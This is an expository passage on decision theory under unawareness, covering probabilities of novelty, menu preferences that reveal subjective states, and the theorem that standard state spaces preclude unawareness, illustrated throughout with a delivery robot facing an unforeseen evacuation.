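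Equal suspicion of every act would not change their order, so the number matters only because the acts differ in their chance of an unknown outcome. If the stairs had a 0.01 chance of an unknown outcome, taken from their chance of failure, the robot would switch at −50 instead of −25. Karni and Vierø's agent can act on its suspicion because it can think that one act is more likely than another to lead to something new, without knowing what.

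Karni and Vierø compare their approach with a model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which has two unforeseen consequences, one better than anything known and one worse. In that model, an agent prefers any act free of surprises to any act that could bring an unfavourable surprise, and it cannot assign surprises a likelihood. If riding the lift could bring an unfavourable surprise and waiting outside could not, the robot would wait and fail to deliver, however unlikely the surprise. With $x$, the robot can weigh a small risk of the unknown against a better chance of delivery.

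The same method can handle forgetfulness. Karni and Vierø suggest that an agent facing a particular decision might define $x$ as "none of the consequences I have included", so that it covers outcomes the agent knows about but has neglected. That would suit the robot whose language model can discuss fire drills while its route planner tracks only the lift, because the planner could reserve some probability for consequences that it omits but other parts of the system represent. However, Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work, and $x$ does not help a robot whose list of possible actions omits calling a member of staff.

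### Where the probability of novelty could come from

The designers still need a basis for the 0.02. In Karni and Vierø's theory, it is a subjective belief that the agent's choices reveal, which is of little use to someone who has to program the belief. Statisticians have studied a related problem, the sampling of species, in which an observer in new terrain wants to know the chance that the next animal belongs to a species nobody has recorded. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, gives the example of an observer who expects black crows and comes across a giant panda.

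Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule in 1838, and an urn shows how it works. The urn starts with one black ball. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they return it with another of the same colour, and whenever they draw the black ball, they return it with a ball of a new colour. Drawing the black ball stands for meeting something new. After $T$ draws the urn holds $T$ coloured balls and the black one, so the chance of novelty on the next draw is

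$$\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

After 1,000 trips, the robot would put the chance of a new kind of outcome at 1/1,001. In Zabell's version of the rule, the urn also starts with one ball for each of the $t$ kinds known beforehand, so the chance is $1/(T+t+1)$, or 1/1,003 if the designers listed two outcomes.

Warren Ewens's 1972 model, which comes from population genetics, gives the black ball a weight $\theta$ instead of 1, and the chance of novelty becomes

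$$\frac{\theta}{T+\theta}.$$

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) presents these formulas as the beliefs of an agent who maximizes expected utility. The agent cannot assign a probability to a particular outcome it has never conceived of, but it can assign one to a pattern, such as "the second trip will end like the first, and the third in some new way". Schipper has the agent treat patterns as equally likely when they contain the same numbers of repetitions. For example, trips 1 and 2 ending alike and trip 3 differently is as likely as trips 2 and 3 ending alike and trip 1 differently. The agent's beliefs must then follow Ewens's formula if three more conditions hold: no pattern is ruled out, the chance of repeating an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the number of trips, and the chance of a new outcome depends only on the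 number of trips. These beliefs also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so discovering a new outcome leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

One choice is enough to reveal $\theta$. After the first trip, we can offer the agent a bet that pays 1 if the second trip ends in a new way, and find the sure amount $z$ that the agent values as much as the bet. If its utility is linear in money, $\theta = z/(1-z)$. De Morgan's rule is the case $\theta = 1$, where the agent thinks the second trip is as likely as not to end in a new way.

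This makes 0.02 look high. A robot that still gives novelty a 2 percent chance after 1,000 trips must have $\theta \approx 20.4$. After its first trip it was about 95 percent sure that the second would end in some new way, and it would have expected about 80 different outcomes over the whole thousand. If the log contains only "delivered" and "failed", the value of $\theta$ that makes two the expected number is about 0.14. The threshold at which the robot gives up the lift moves accordingly, if its chance of delivery by lift stays at 0.80 and the stairs carry no risk of novelty:

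| Rule after 1,000 trips | Chance of novelty | Robot takes the stairs if the unknown is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Ewens, $\theta = 20.4$ | 0.02 | −25 |
| De Morgan ($\theta = 1$) | 0.001 | −500 |
| Ewens, $\theta = 0.14$ | 0.00014 | −3,600 |

With either of the smaller probabilities, an unknown worth −50 would not get the robot out of the lift.

However, a log with only two possible entries may be the wrong evidence. Schipper also covers a rule with a second parameter, $\alpha$, under which past novelties raise the chance of further ones. If the robot has met $k$ different outcomes, the chance that the next is new is $(\alpha k + \theta)/(T + \theta)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, a log of 1,000 trips gives about 0.002 if it contains two kinds of outcome and 0.021 if it contains forty. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990), in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved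 Outcomes*, study an estimator that needs no prior weight for the black ball. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. If twenty of the 1,000 trips each ended in a way seen only once, the estimate would be 0.02. If the operator files all twenty under "failed", the estimate for the same trips drops to zero.

The designers therefore have to decide what counts as a different outcome, and which trips belong in the same urn, before any of these rules can help. Karni and Vierø's model requires a separate chance of novelty for each act, and the obvious approach is to keep a separate log for each. Say the robot has taken the lift 900 times and the stairs 100 times, and has never waited outside. By Zabell's version of De Morgan's rule, with two outcomes known beforehand, the chance of an unlisted outcome is 1/903 in the lift, 1/103 on the stairs and 1/3 outside the building.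 A robot that assigns a low utility to the unknown outcome would then avoid waiting above all, even though waiting is the only harmless act in an evacuation. Schipper mentions Karni's recent extension of Ewens's model to several urns, but using several urns does not by itself remove the penalty on acts the robot has rarely tried.

Schipper's symmetry condition is reasonable when each draw is made in a similar way. A thousand trips through a quiet building are poor evidence about a trip through a building that people are leaving in a hurry. His agent also has beliefs only about whether something new will occur, not about what it will be like. Karni and Vierø note that the statisticians' solution likewise puts no value on the new species. An agent that uses the urn to get a probability for $x$ therefore still needs another source for $u^*(x)$.

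### One number for every unknown

An evacuation is a single event that makes both routes bad, so suppose the 0.02 probability belongs to the state in which lift and stairs both yield $x$ and waiting yields an ordinary failed delivery. The lift is then worth $8 + 0.02\,u^*(x)$, the stairs $7.5 + 0.02\,u^*(x)$ and waiting 0. The lift is always worth more than the stairs, so the robot never takes the stairs. It takes the lift if $u^*(x)$ is above −400 and stays outside if it is below. The true values in an evacuation are −50 in the lift and −20 on the stairs, but the model has to assign both the same value. It can represent waiting as having a familiar result in this state, but it can't represent one unfamiliar result as worse than another.

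Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, addresses this weakness in the model she built with Karni. She points out that someone may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. Her main example is a person offered two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. The person associates the first with some unheard-of benefit and the second with some unheard-of harm, and so prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, but no vaccine to the second. An analyst who records both as "vaccine" will see the person prefer vaccination to no vaccination and also the reverse. The person is consistent, but the analyst has used a single $x$ for two different expectations.

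Vierø lets the agent divide the unknown into as many kinds as it likes, for example "something good", "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience". With two actions, two known consequences and two kinds of unknown, the agent has $4^2 = 16$ states in mind, but an observer can distinguish only nine. The observer can verify that something unlisted happened but not whether the agent had expected it to be terrible. Vierø therefore allows bets to yield only known consequences.

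The mathematical change is small. Karni and Vierø require the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries over acts whenever they give the same chances of the same consequences, including $x$, in every state. Vierø requires this only when all the consequences are known. An action $a$ is then worth

$$V(a) = \sum_{s:\,s(a)\in C} \pi(s)\,u(s(a)) \; + \sum_{s:\,s(a)=x} \pi(s)\,u_x(s,a),$$

where $s(a)$ is the consequence of $a$ in state $s$. The single number $u^*(x)$ has become a function $u_x(s,a)$ of both the state and the act.

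The robot can now value the unknown at −50 in the lift and −20 on the stairs. With the same 0.02 chance on both routes, the lift is worth $8 - 1 = 7$ and the stairs $7.5 - 0.4 = 7.1$, so the robot takes the stairs, which no value of $u^*(x)$ could have made it do. Waiting is worth 0, still much less than either route. The robot would stay outside only if it gave an unlisted outcome a much higher probability, and it would have to base that probability on something it noticed that day.

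An observer can check whether an agent needs the richer model by offering it a choice between two acts that have the same known consequences in every state but one, and that both lead to $x$ in that state. If the agent strictly prefers one of them, it must expect different things from the two unknowns. Vierø shows that an observer cannot tell from choices how many kinds of unknown the agent has in mind once there is more than one, because the agent values any intermediate kind the same as some lottery between the best and the worst. A designer can therefore reproduce the behaviour with just two kinds.

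With three acts and two known outcomes there are 27 states, and each act leads to $x$ in nine of them, so the extra freedom leaves the designers with 27 numbers to set where Karni and Vierø had one. Vierø's axioms guarantee that such numbers exist for a consistent agent but don't restrict their values. She also stresses that they express what the agent expects beforehand and may turn out to be wrong. An agent that expected the unknown to be worse on the stairs than in the lift would satisfy every axiom and still take the lift during the evacuation.

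Designers who never thought of an evacuation could still have some grounds for choosing the right numbers. A robot in a lift cannot change course until the doors open, while one on the stairs can turn back and one outside still has all its options. Designers could reasonably expect an unknown event to be worse for a robot with no way out. But $u_x(s,a)$ only records that judgement, because Vierø's agent makes one final choice and the model has no later decision for the open options to affect. She contrasts this with models of choice among menus, where the agent decides now which options to keep and picks one of them later.

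## The case for inferring states from choices among menus

In 1979, David Kreps built a theory around an agent's later choice from a menu, although the theorist observes only the choice of menu. Kreps starts with a finite set $B$ of options and the agent's ranking of menus of these options, without assuming a list of states. From this ranking, he infers which possibilities the agent must be allowing for.

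Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* explains the idea with a diner who has to pick a menu today for a dinner several months away. A diner who already knows what they will want values a menu only for its best dish, and so cannot strictly prefer {fish, steak} to both {fish} and {steak}. A diner who does strictly prefer it to both must think that they might want the fish and might want the steak.

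Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. In a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, he asks what behaviour would reveal "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies". He proposes looking at how much flexibility the agent wants to keep. An agent who expects unforeseen events will not want to commit to a plan, even one that covers every contingency it can name.

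That last condition matters because the robot already has an ordinary reason to value the menu {lift, stairs}: the lift may be broken. To set this reason aside, we can let the robot commit to the plan "lift if it works, stairs if it doesn't", which is worth 9.2 on the listed states, as much as keeping both routes open. If the robot would still give something up to add "or wait outside", the reason cannot be that the lift may be broken. The test is not conclusive, because the robot might have a particular event in mind that the plan cannot express, but it shows that the robot regards its list of states as too coarse.

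### From menus to states

Kreps needs three conditions on the ranking. Write $x \succsim x'$ when the agent likes menu $x$ at least as much as menu $x'$, and $x \sim x'$ when it is indifferent. The ranking must be complete and transitive. A larger menu must never be worse:

$$x \subseteq x' \implies x' \succsim x.$$

And options that add nothing to a menu must add nothing when the menu grows:

$$x \sim x \cup x' \implies x \cup x'' \sim x \cup x' \cup x''.$$

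The robot with two listed states satisfies all of these conditions. Waiting adds nothing to {stairs}, so it adds nothing to {lift, stairs} either. A robot that valued "wait" only when the lift was also on the menu, perhaps because it could wait for a repair and then ride up, would violate the last condition. In Kreps's theory the choice from the menu is final, so an option has no value as a step towards another one.

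Kreps proved that an agent with such a ranking behaves as if there were a set $S$ and a function $U$ such that it values a menu at

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s).$$

Each $s$ is a subjective state, a possible future ranking of the options. The agent acts as though it will learn $s$ before it chooses from the menu and will then take the best option on the menu. The formula has no separate probabilities because $U$ already includes them. If the lift works with probability 0.8 and riding it is then worth 10, the value of $U$ for the lift in that state is 8.

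Three options form seven menus, and these are the robot's values for them, with and without an extra state:

| Menu | Two listed states | With a third state of weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| {lift} | 8 | 7.42 |
| {stairs} | 6 | 5.74 |
| {wait} | 2 | 1.98 |
| {lift, stairs} | 9.2 | 8.908 |
| {lift, wait} | 8.4 | 8.316 |
| {stairs, wait} | 6 | 5.94 |
| {lift, stairs, wait} | 9.2 | 9.108 |

An observer who saw only the ranking in the middle column could infer two things about the states the robot allows for. The robot prefers {lift, stairs} to either route alone, so it must allow for a state in which the lift is better and another in which the stairs are better. It is indifferent between {stairs} and {stairs, wait}, so it allows for no state in which waiting is better than the stairs.

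Suppose that the robot would give up a little to keep "wait" on the menu alongside both routes. No weighting of the listed states can explain this, because the stairs are better than waiting in both of them. The model has to include a state in which waiting is best. The right-hand column gives such a state a weight of 0.01, scales the other weights down to 0.792 and 0.198, and uses the evacuation's payoffs of −50, −20 and 0. Adding "wait" to the two routes then raises the menu's value from 8.908 to 9.108. Nobody has named the new state, and the robot needs no concept of an evacuation. Its choices show only that it allows for circumstances in which it would rather be outside.

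A robot that doesn't suspect its list is incomplete would place no value on having "wait" on the menu, and Kreps's method would give it two states. The evacuation would then be missing from the model as well as from the robot's list. So the method can detect unawareness from choices among menus only if the robot suspects that it has missed something.

Kreps's theory also derives from behaviour the set of payoffs inside a coarse state, which Ghirardato had to take as given. Dekel and colleagues describe a version of Kreps's model in which the agent chooses a contract $f$ that assigns a menu $f(s)$ to every state $s$ on its own coarse list. The contract's value is

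$$V(f) = \sum_{s}\sum_{\theta}\max_{b \in f(s)} U(b,\theta,s),$$

where the values of $\theta$ are the finer possibilities that the theorist infers inside each coarse state. Take the investor who thinks only about rain, and suppose that investing in Haiti is worth 6.7 when it rains. If this is the average of a 97 percent chance of 10 and a 3 percent chance of −100, and the investor will find out which before committing the money, then the option of saving instead (worth 0 in the rain) raises the value to $0.97 \times 10 = 9.7$. If the investment is worth 6.7 for certain, the option of saving adds nothing. Skiadas's table has the same number in both cases, but the investor's preferences among menus differ.

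### An agent who counts items

The weakness of Kreps's theorem is that many different sets of states can fit the same ranking. Dekel and colleagues show this with an agent who cares only about the number of items on the menu and always prefers more. With three items, $c$, $d$ and $e$, either of these lists of states represents the agent:

| Item | One favourite: $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_3$ | Full ranking: $\theta'_1$ | $\theta'_2$ | $\theta'_3$ |
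|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $d$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $e$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On the one-favourite list, menus of one, two and three items are worth 1, 2 and 3. On the full-ranking list, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both lists order the menus the same way, so an observer cannot tell the lists apart from choices among menus. Yet the lists share no ranking, since every state on the one-favourite list contains a tie and no state on the full-ranking list does. A list of all six states also represents the agent, with the menus worth 4, 7 and 9.

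Here three subjective states and six describe the same agent, so the number of states does not measure how worried the agent is about what it cannot foresee. Likewise, an engineer who inferred a third state for the robot could not be sure that a list of quite different states would not fit just as well.

Inferring states is even harder if the agent sometimes wants fewer options. People may prefer a smaller menu because they expect to be tempted, gain a strategic advantage from commitment, or find long menus hard to think about. The theorist can represent this by giving some states a negative weight, so that the agent regrets in advance what it will choose in them. Dekel and colleagues construct a ranking in which the same state has a weight of 2 on one list and −1 on another. The observer then can't tell whether the agent would welcome a choice in that state or prefer to avoid one.

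### Menus of lotteries

Dekel and colleagues address this problem by letting menus contain lotteries over the options. For example, if a menu offers a choice between $c$ and a lottery with even chances of $d$ and $e$, we can ask whether the agent would prefer the menu with a lottery with even chances of $c$ and $d$ added.

On the one-favourite list, the original menu is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. The new lottery has utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the three states, never more than the menu already offers, so the larger menu is also worth 2. On the full-ranking list, the original menu is worth $2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5$. The new lottery has a utility of 1.5 in $\theta'_2$, where the original menu offers only 1, so the larger menu is worth 5. Of the two agents, only the one with the full-ranking states would pay to add the lottery to the menu.

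Lotteries over dinners sound contrived, although Dekel and colleagues point out that diners care about spices and textures, and that any dish is something of a gamble on those. Lotteries are less strange for a machine, since an engineer can easily add "toss a coin between the lift and the stairs" to the robot's options.

The calculation assumed that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility in every state. With that restriction, all of the authors' representations have the form

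$$V(x) = u\Big(\big(\sup_{\beta \in x} U(\beta,s)\big)_{s \in S}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a lottery and $u$ combines the best utilities in the various states into a single value. Kreps simply added them up. Here $u$ can be more general, and the conditions on the agent's ranking determine how general. Three conditions apply throughout: the ranking is consistent (a weak order), it is continuous, and the agent is not indifferent among all menus. The others, including two corrections from 2007, are as follows.

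| Representation | How the agent combines utilities across states | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | In any way that makes every state matter sometimes | Indifference to randomization |
| Ordinal | More utility in any state is always better | Monotonicity, weak independence |
| Additive | By a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights | Independence, L continuity |

Indifference to randomization means that the agent neither gains nor loses if it may also toss coins among the options on its menu. In symbols, $x \sim \mathrm{conv}(x)$, where $\mathrm{conv}(x)$ contains every mixture of lotteries in $x$. This asks very little, and the weak representation even covers an agent that judges each menu by its worst state. Monotonicity is Kreps's condition that larger menus are never worse. Independence is the condition that if $x \succ x'$, then

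$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)\bar{x} \;\succ\; \lambda x' + (1-\lambda)\bar{x}$$

for any third menu $\bar{x}$ and any $\lambda$ above 0 and up to 1, where mixing two menus means mixing each lottery in one with each lottery in the other. Weak independence requires this only when $x'$ is part of $x$.

Dekel and colleagues defend independence with an argument about timing, which compares two arrangements. In the first, a fair coin decides whether the robot gets the menu {lift, stairs} or has to wait outside. In the second, the robot chooses between the gambles "lift or wait" and "stairs or wait" before the coin is tossed. If its later preferences obey expected utility, it will pick the gamble with the lift exactly when it would have picked the lift from the menu, so both arrangements give it the same chances of each outcome. The argument suits an agent that cannot describe the circumstances in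 which it would prefer the lift, because the agent only has to accept that such circumstances could exist.

The main theorem is that if an agent has a weak representation with finitely many states, then all its weak representations have the same states. The function $u$ is also unique, apart from relabelling the states and rescaling the utilities. If there are infinitely many states, the states in different representations can differ only in limiting cases.

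The proof is geometric. With three options, the lotteries form a triangle, and expected utility makes every indifference curve a straight line across it. Suppose two lists represent the same agent, but one includes a ranking missing from the other. An indifference line for each ranking on either list can form one side of a polygon, and the lotteries inside can serve as a menu. Removing the disputed ranking's side enlarges the menu, but its best lottery improves only by that ranking, because the other rankings' lines still bound the menu. On the list without the disputed ranking, the agent must be indifferent to the change. The ranking therefore never matters on the list that includes it, which contradicts the requirement that every state matter sometimes.

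If an agent's future rankings don't have to obey expected utility, the states are again not unique, but Dekel and colleagues prove that in the ordinal case the expected-utility list is the shortest available. They also call one agent more uncertain than another if it cares about every addition to a menu that the other cares about. With finitely many states, the more uncertain agent must have all the other's states and may have some of its own. In this sense, the robot that allows for a third state is more uncertain than its two-state counterpart.

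Lotteries also reveal more about what the robot expects in the third state. With the evacuation's payoffs, the robot is indifferent in that state between the stairs and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of waiting and a 40 percent chance of the lift ($0.4 \times -50 = -20$). Ordinary menus would reveal only that waiting is best in some state. With menus of lotteries, an observer could recover this trade-off without anyone mentioning an evacuation.

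Nehring (1999) instead gives the agent preferences over Savage acts whose consequences are menus. Dekel and colleagues explain that he obtains uniqueness by allowing only two levels of utility, so that a subjective state sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable. This can produce more states than necessary. The two-state robot needs four such states, not counting one in which everything is acceptable. The acceptable options in these four are only the lift, only the stairs, either route, and anything but the lift.

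The 2001 theorems needed some correction. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in the corrigendum *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, credit Jacob Sagi with a counterexample to the ordinal result. Sagi's agent has two states. The prizes $a$, $b$ and $c$ have utilities of 0, 0 and 2 in the first state and 0, 1 and 2 in the second. The agent values a menu by multiplying the best utilities it offers in each state. Both {a} and {a, b} are therefore worth 0, although $b$ is better than $a$ in the second state. This agent satisfies the original axioms, but no strictly increasing $u$ can represent it. The corrected version of weak independence also covers indifference, so if $b$ adds nothing to {a}, it must still add nothing after the agent mixes both menus with $c$. Sagi's agent violates this, since mixing the menus equally with $c$ makes the first worth 1 and the second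 worth 1.5.

The additive result needed L continuity, which in effect limits how fast a menu's value can change as its lotteries change. There must be a constant $N$ such that $V(y) - V(x) \le N\,d(x,y)$, where $d$ is the distance between the menus. This condition is unnecessary if there are finitely many states or if the agent never prefers a smaller menu. Both are true of the robot, so the mistake would not have affected it.

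### Why the probabilities stay hidden

An observer can infer the third state from the robot's choices among menus of lotteries, but not its probability of 0.01. The robot would give up 0.2 to keep "wait" because $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$, but $0.1 \times 2$ gives the same value. A second robot could give the third state a weight of 0.1 and have payoffs there one-tenth as large, at −5, −2 and 0. If it also gave the listed states weights of 0.72 and 0.18 and had payoffs there 1.1 times as large, it would rank every menu exactly as the original robot does. Yet the original expects serious trouble on one trip in a hundred, while the second expects a nuisance on one trip in ten. An observer therefore can't tell from a robot's choices among menus how likely it thinks an unlisted event is.

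Savage could recover probabilities because he assumed that a consequence is worth the same in every state. We can't assume that here, because subjective states differ only in what the options are worth. Dekel and colleagues suggest restoring part of the assumption by adding something, such as money, whose value does not depend on the state. Suppose the robot has an operating budget, counts each unit of it as one unit of utility in every state, and can add "wait, for a fee of $t$" to the menu {lift, stairs}. It would use the option only in the third state, so the addition is worth $0.01 \times (20 - t)$ and becomes worthless at a fee of 20. For the other robot, the addition is worth $0.1 \times (2 - t)$ and becomes worthless at a fee of 2. The fee at which the addition becomes worthless equals the gain from waiting, and dividing 0.2, the value of the addition when there is no fee, by that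 gain gives the probability.

Dekel and colleagues left the axioms for this version to later work. The version also makes a strong demand, that an agent know money will keep its value in circumstances the agent cannot describe. The husband in Aumann's letter to Savage would have little use for money if his wife died, so he could not say that money would keep its value even in a circumstance he clearly had in mind.

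Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public information instead of money. His agent chooses an act $g$ that assigns a menu to each objective state $i$, meaning a state that everyone can observe. The act's value is

$$V(g) = \sum_{i} \phi(i)\int_S \max_{\alpha \in g(i)} U_s(\alpha)\,d\mu_i(s),$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the probability of the objective state and $\mu_i$ gives the agent's beliefs about its future tastes once it knows $i$.

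His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract today and will learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low. A court can observe consumer confidence but not demand, so the contract can only specify a menu of quantities for each level of confidence. Suppose the retailer thinks high demand has probability 0.6 if confidence is high and 0.2 if it is low. After allowing for $\phi$, an extra option that helps only when demand is high is three times as valuable in the high-confidence clause as in the low-confidence clause. An option that helps only when demand is low is half as valuable in the high-confidence clause as in the low-confidence clause. An observer can find both ratios from the trades the retailer would accept between the clauses. If $q$ is the unknown probability of high demand when confidence is low, the first ratio implies that the probability is $3q$ when confidence is high.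 The second ratio then gives $1 - 3q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$, so $q = 0.2$. If confidence carried no information about demand, both ratios would be one and any $q$ would fit.

In general, the agent's beliefs must respond to the objective states in at least as many independent ways as there are relevant tastes. Sadowski's axiom for this requires that whenever two menus differ in value for some relevant taste, the agent strictly prefers one of them in some objective state. To identify the probabilities of the robot's three subjective states, an observer would need at least three signals, such as a quiet lobby, a crowded lobby and an out-of-order sign, and someone would have to list them beforehand. The probabilities are unique only if we also assume that signals change the agent's beliefs but not its utilities. Sadowski shows that this assumption doesn't restrict the agent's choice of act, so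 no such choice could refute it.

An observer can also use what the agent later picks from its menu. Ahn and Sarver (2013) prove that choices among menus, combined with the frequencies of later choices from them, identify both the probabilities of the subjective states and the relative sizes of the utilities. If the robot keeps "wait" on its menu and uses it on one trip in a hundred, the observer has the missing 0.01, provided that the robot correctly anticipates its own choices. They also characterize an agent that completely overlooks some of the states that later arise. A robot that would have paid nothing for "wait", but uses it when people are pouring out of the building, fits that description. The observer could not have detected this from the robot's choice of menu alone.

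### Foreseen payoffs and unforeseen events

Dekel and colleagues set out to model an agent that cannot think of everything that might happen, but the agent in their model has a coherent view of every payoff it might face. They raise this difficulty themselves, and it is the most serious one for their approach. They ask, "do we really have unforeseen contingencies?" if the agent foresees all that.

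Dekel and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the representation is literally true. If it is, the agent replaces the events it can't foresee with payoffs that it can, and they concede that it then arguably has no truly unforeseen contingencies. Alternatively, the agent may only behave as if it had such a list of payoffs. In the first case, the robot might have a variable for "something makes it better to be outside", with a weight and three payoffs attached. In the second, its engineers might have given it a crude habit of giving up a little to avoid closing off its last way out, and the third state would exist only in the observer's account. The robot's choices would be the same either way, so the theorem can't be used to tell which reading is correct, and Dekel and colleagues mostly write of "subjective contingencies" to avoid committing themselves. They regard their axioms partly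 as a guide to where one might look for sensible behaviour that the theory excludes.

The difference between the readings matters for contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that if the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and the probabilities of each, being unable to foresee physical events need not limit what a contract can achieve. In their simplest illustration, a buyer will need one particular good, worth $v$, but nobody can yet say which. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes. The buyer then either accepts it and pays $v$ or rejects it and pays nothing, so the seller gets paid only by offering the right good. The parties can divide the gains with an upfront transfer, and the contract never has to describe the good.

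Their general result works in a similar way. The contract refers to future actions by number and specifies which payoffs the parties should receive. Once the state of the world is known, one party announces the feasible actions and says which number refers to each. The other can challenge the announcement, and the contract sets penalties that make it best for both to be honest. Maskin and Tirole prove that under certain conditions, the parties do as well as they would have with a full description of every state.

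One condition is that the best contract should treat two states alike if they differ only in ways that leave everybody's preferences unchanged. Maskin and Tirole give an example in which this fails. A worker makes a widget that turns out blue if the worker has made an effort and red otherwise, and nobody cares about the colour itself. A contract that paid for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly without exposing the worker to the risk of a bad result. But if nobody foresees the colours, the contract cannot mention them, and once the widget exists neither party's preferences depend on its colour, so no announcement scheme can reveal it. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, although a little risk aversion can sometimes replace that commitment.

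Maskin and Tirole think the usual models assume people are too rational for unforeseen events to matter, and they call for a weaker form of rationality. They do not conclude that such events are unimportant in practice. The theorem requires people to correctly anticipate the payoffs of whatever happens. Dekel and colleagues add that this assumption does not seem reasonable under Kreps's interpretation, though they doubt that dropping it would lead to interesting results.

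The theorem also depends on the literal reading. Dekel and colleagues observe that parties who merely act as if they foresaw their payoffs do not seem able to use the mechanism, because they have no payoffs in mind to write into the contract. The robot's operator could copy −50, −20 and 0 into a service agreement if the robot really stores those numbers for its nameless state, but not if it only has a habit of keeping a way out.

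## The case for several state spaces, or none

Savage's theory assumes a single list of states, while the menu theorists derive one. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) prove that no single list of the usual kind can describe an agent that is unaware of something, if unawareness has three properties that seem hard to give up. In response, some theorists give the agent and the analyst separate lists. Others leave states out of the decision problem and derive them from the language in which the agent frames its choices.

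### The theorem

A standard model of knowledge has a set of states $\Omega$. At each state $\omega$ the agent considers some set of states $P(\omega)$ possible, and it knows an event $E$ if $E$ holds in all of them:

$$K(E) = \{\omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}.$$

The states outside $E$ form the event $\neg E$, so $\neg K(E)$ is the event that the agent doesn't know $E$. In the textbook version, the sets $P(\omega)$ divide $\Omega$ into cells that don't overlap, so an agent who doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. He can go through every pair of teams and notice that he doesn't know this result. But the textbook version can't describe a fan who has never imagined a franchise in Toulouse, because he doesn't know that the league will set one up and doesn't know that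 he doesn't know it.

In 1989 John Geanakoplos proposed letting the cells overlap. In his example, a scientist running a routine experiment has never considered that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. In state $a$ it is disintegrating, the experiment gives a strange result, and she works out why, so $P(a) = \{a\}$. In state $b$ the ozone layer is fine, the result is the usual one, and she learns nothing, so $P(b) = \{a, b\}$. She knows $\{a\}$ only in state $a$, so $\neg K(\{a\}) = \{b\}$. She never knows $\{b\}$, because she considers $a$ possible in both states. So in state $b$ she doesn't know $\{a\}$, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

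In state $b$ she considers $a$ possible, although the idea is supposed never to have crossed her mind, so her lack of knowledge only resembles unawareness. Modica and Rustichini nevertheless define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. By that definition, she is unaware in $b$ that the ozone might be disintegrating but aware that it might not be, since she always knows that she doesn't know $\{b\}$. Because $b$ is the only state in which she is unaware of $\{a\}$, the event of her being unaware of $\{a\}$ is $\{b\}$, so she is aware of that event too.

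Dekel and colleagues avoid relying on any one definition. They let $U(E)$ be the event that the agent is unaware of $E$ and require only three things of it:

- Plausibility: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K\neg K(E)$. An agent unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that it doesn't.
- KU introspection: $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$. The agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
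- AU introspection: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$. An agent unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of $E$.

Any knowledge operator built from possibility sets has two further properties. Necessitation, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, means that the agent always knows whatever holds in every state. Monotonicity means that if $E \subseteq F$, then $K(E) \subseteq K(F)$.

Now let $E$ be an evacuation. AU introspection takes us from $U(E)$ to $U(U(E))$. Plausibility, applied to the event $U(E)$ instead of $E$, takes us from there to $\neg K(\neg K(U(E)))$. By KU introspection $K(U(E))$ is empty, so its complement is the whole of $\Omega$:

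$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega).$$

Wherever the robot is unaware of evacuations, it therefore doesn't know even $\Omega$. Necessitation rules this out, so $U(E)$ is empty and there is nothing the robot is unaware of. Monotonicity allows it, but implies that $K(F) \subseteq K(\Omega)$ for every event $F$, because $F$ is part of $\Omega$. So a robot that doesn't know $\Omega$ knows nothing at all.

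Giving up both properties leaves room for some unawareness. Dekel and colleagues construct an example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$ in which the agent, in state $c$, knows that the state is $a$ or $c$ but doesn't know that it is $a$, $b$ or $c$. They exclude such cases with a weaker requirement that an agent aware of $F$ must know the obvious tautologies about it, such as "if $F$, then $F$". In a single state space every tautology is the same event, $\Omega$, so $\neg U(F) \subseteq K(\Omega)$ for every $F$. Together with the line above, this gives $U(E) \subseteq U(F)$. An agent unaware of one thing is therefore unaware of everything, so the model can't represent a robot that knows the lift works but has never heard of evacuations.

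### Where the proof can be resisted

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions about statements. The first is that each statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that if two statements hold in exactly the same states, an agent that knows or is aware of one also knows or is aware of the other. The end of the proof relies on the second assumption. "The robot does not know that it is unaware of evacuations" holds in every state, so in the model it is the same event as "the lift works or it doesn't". A robot that knows the lift either works or doesn't therefore counts as knowing something about evacuations that it could not formulate.

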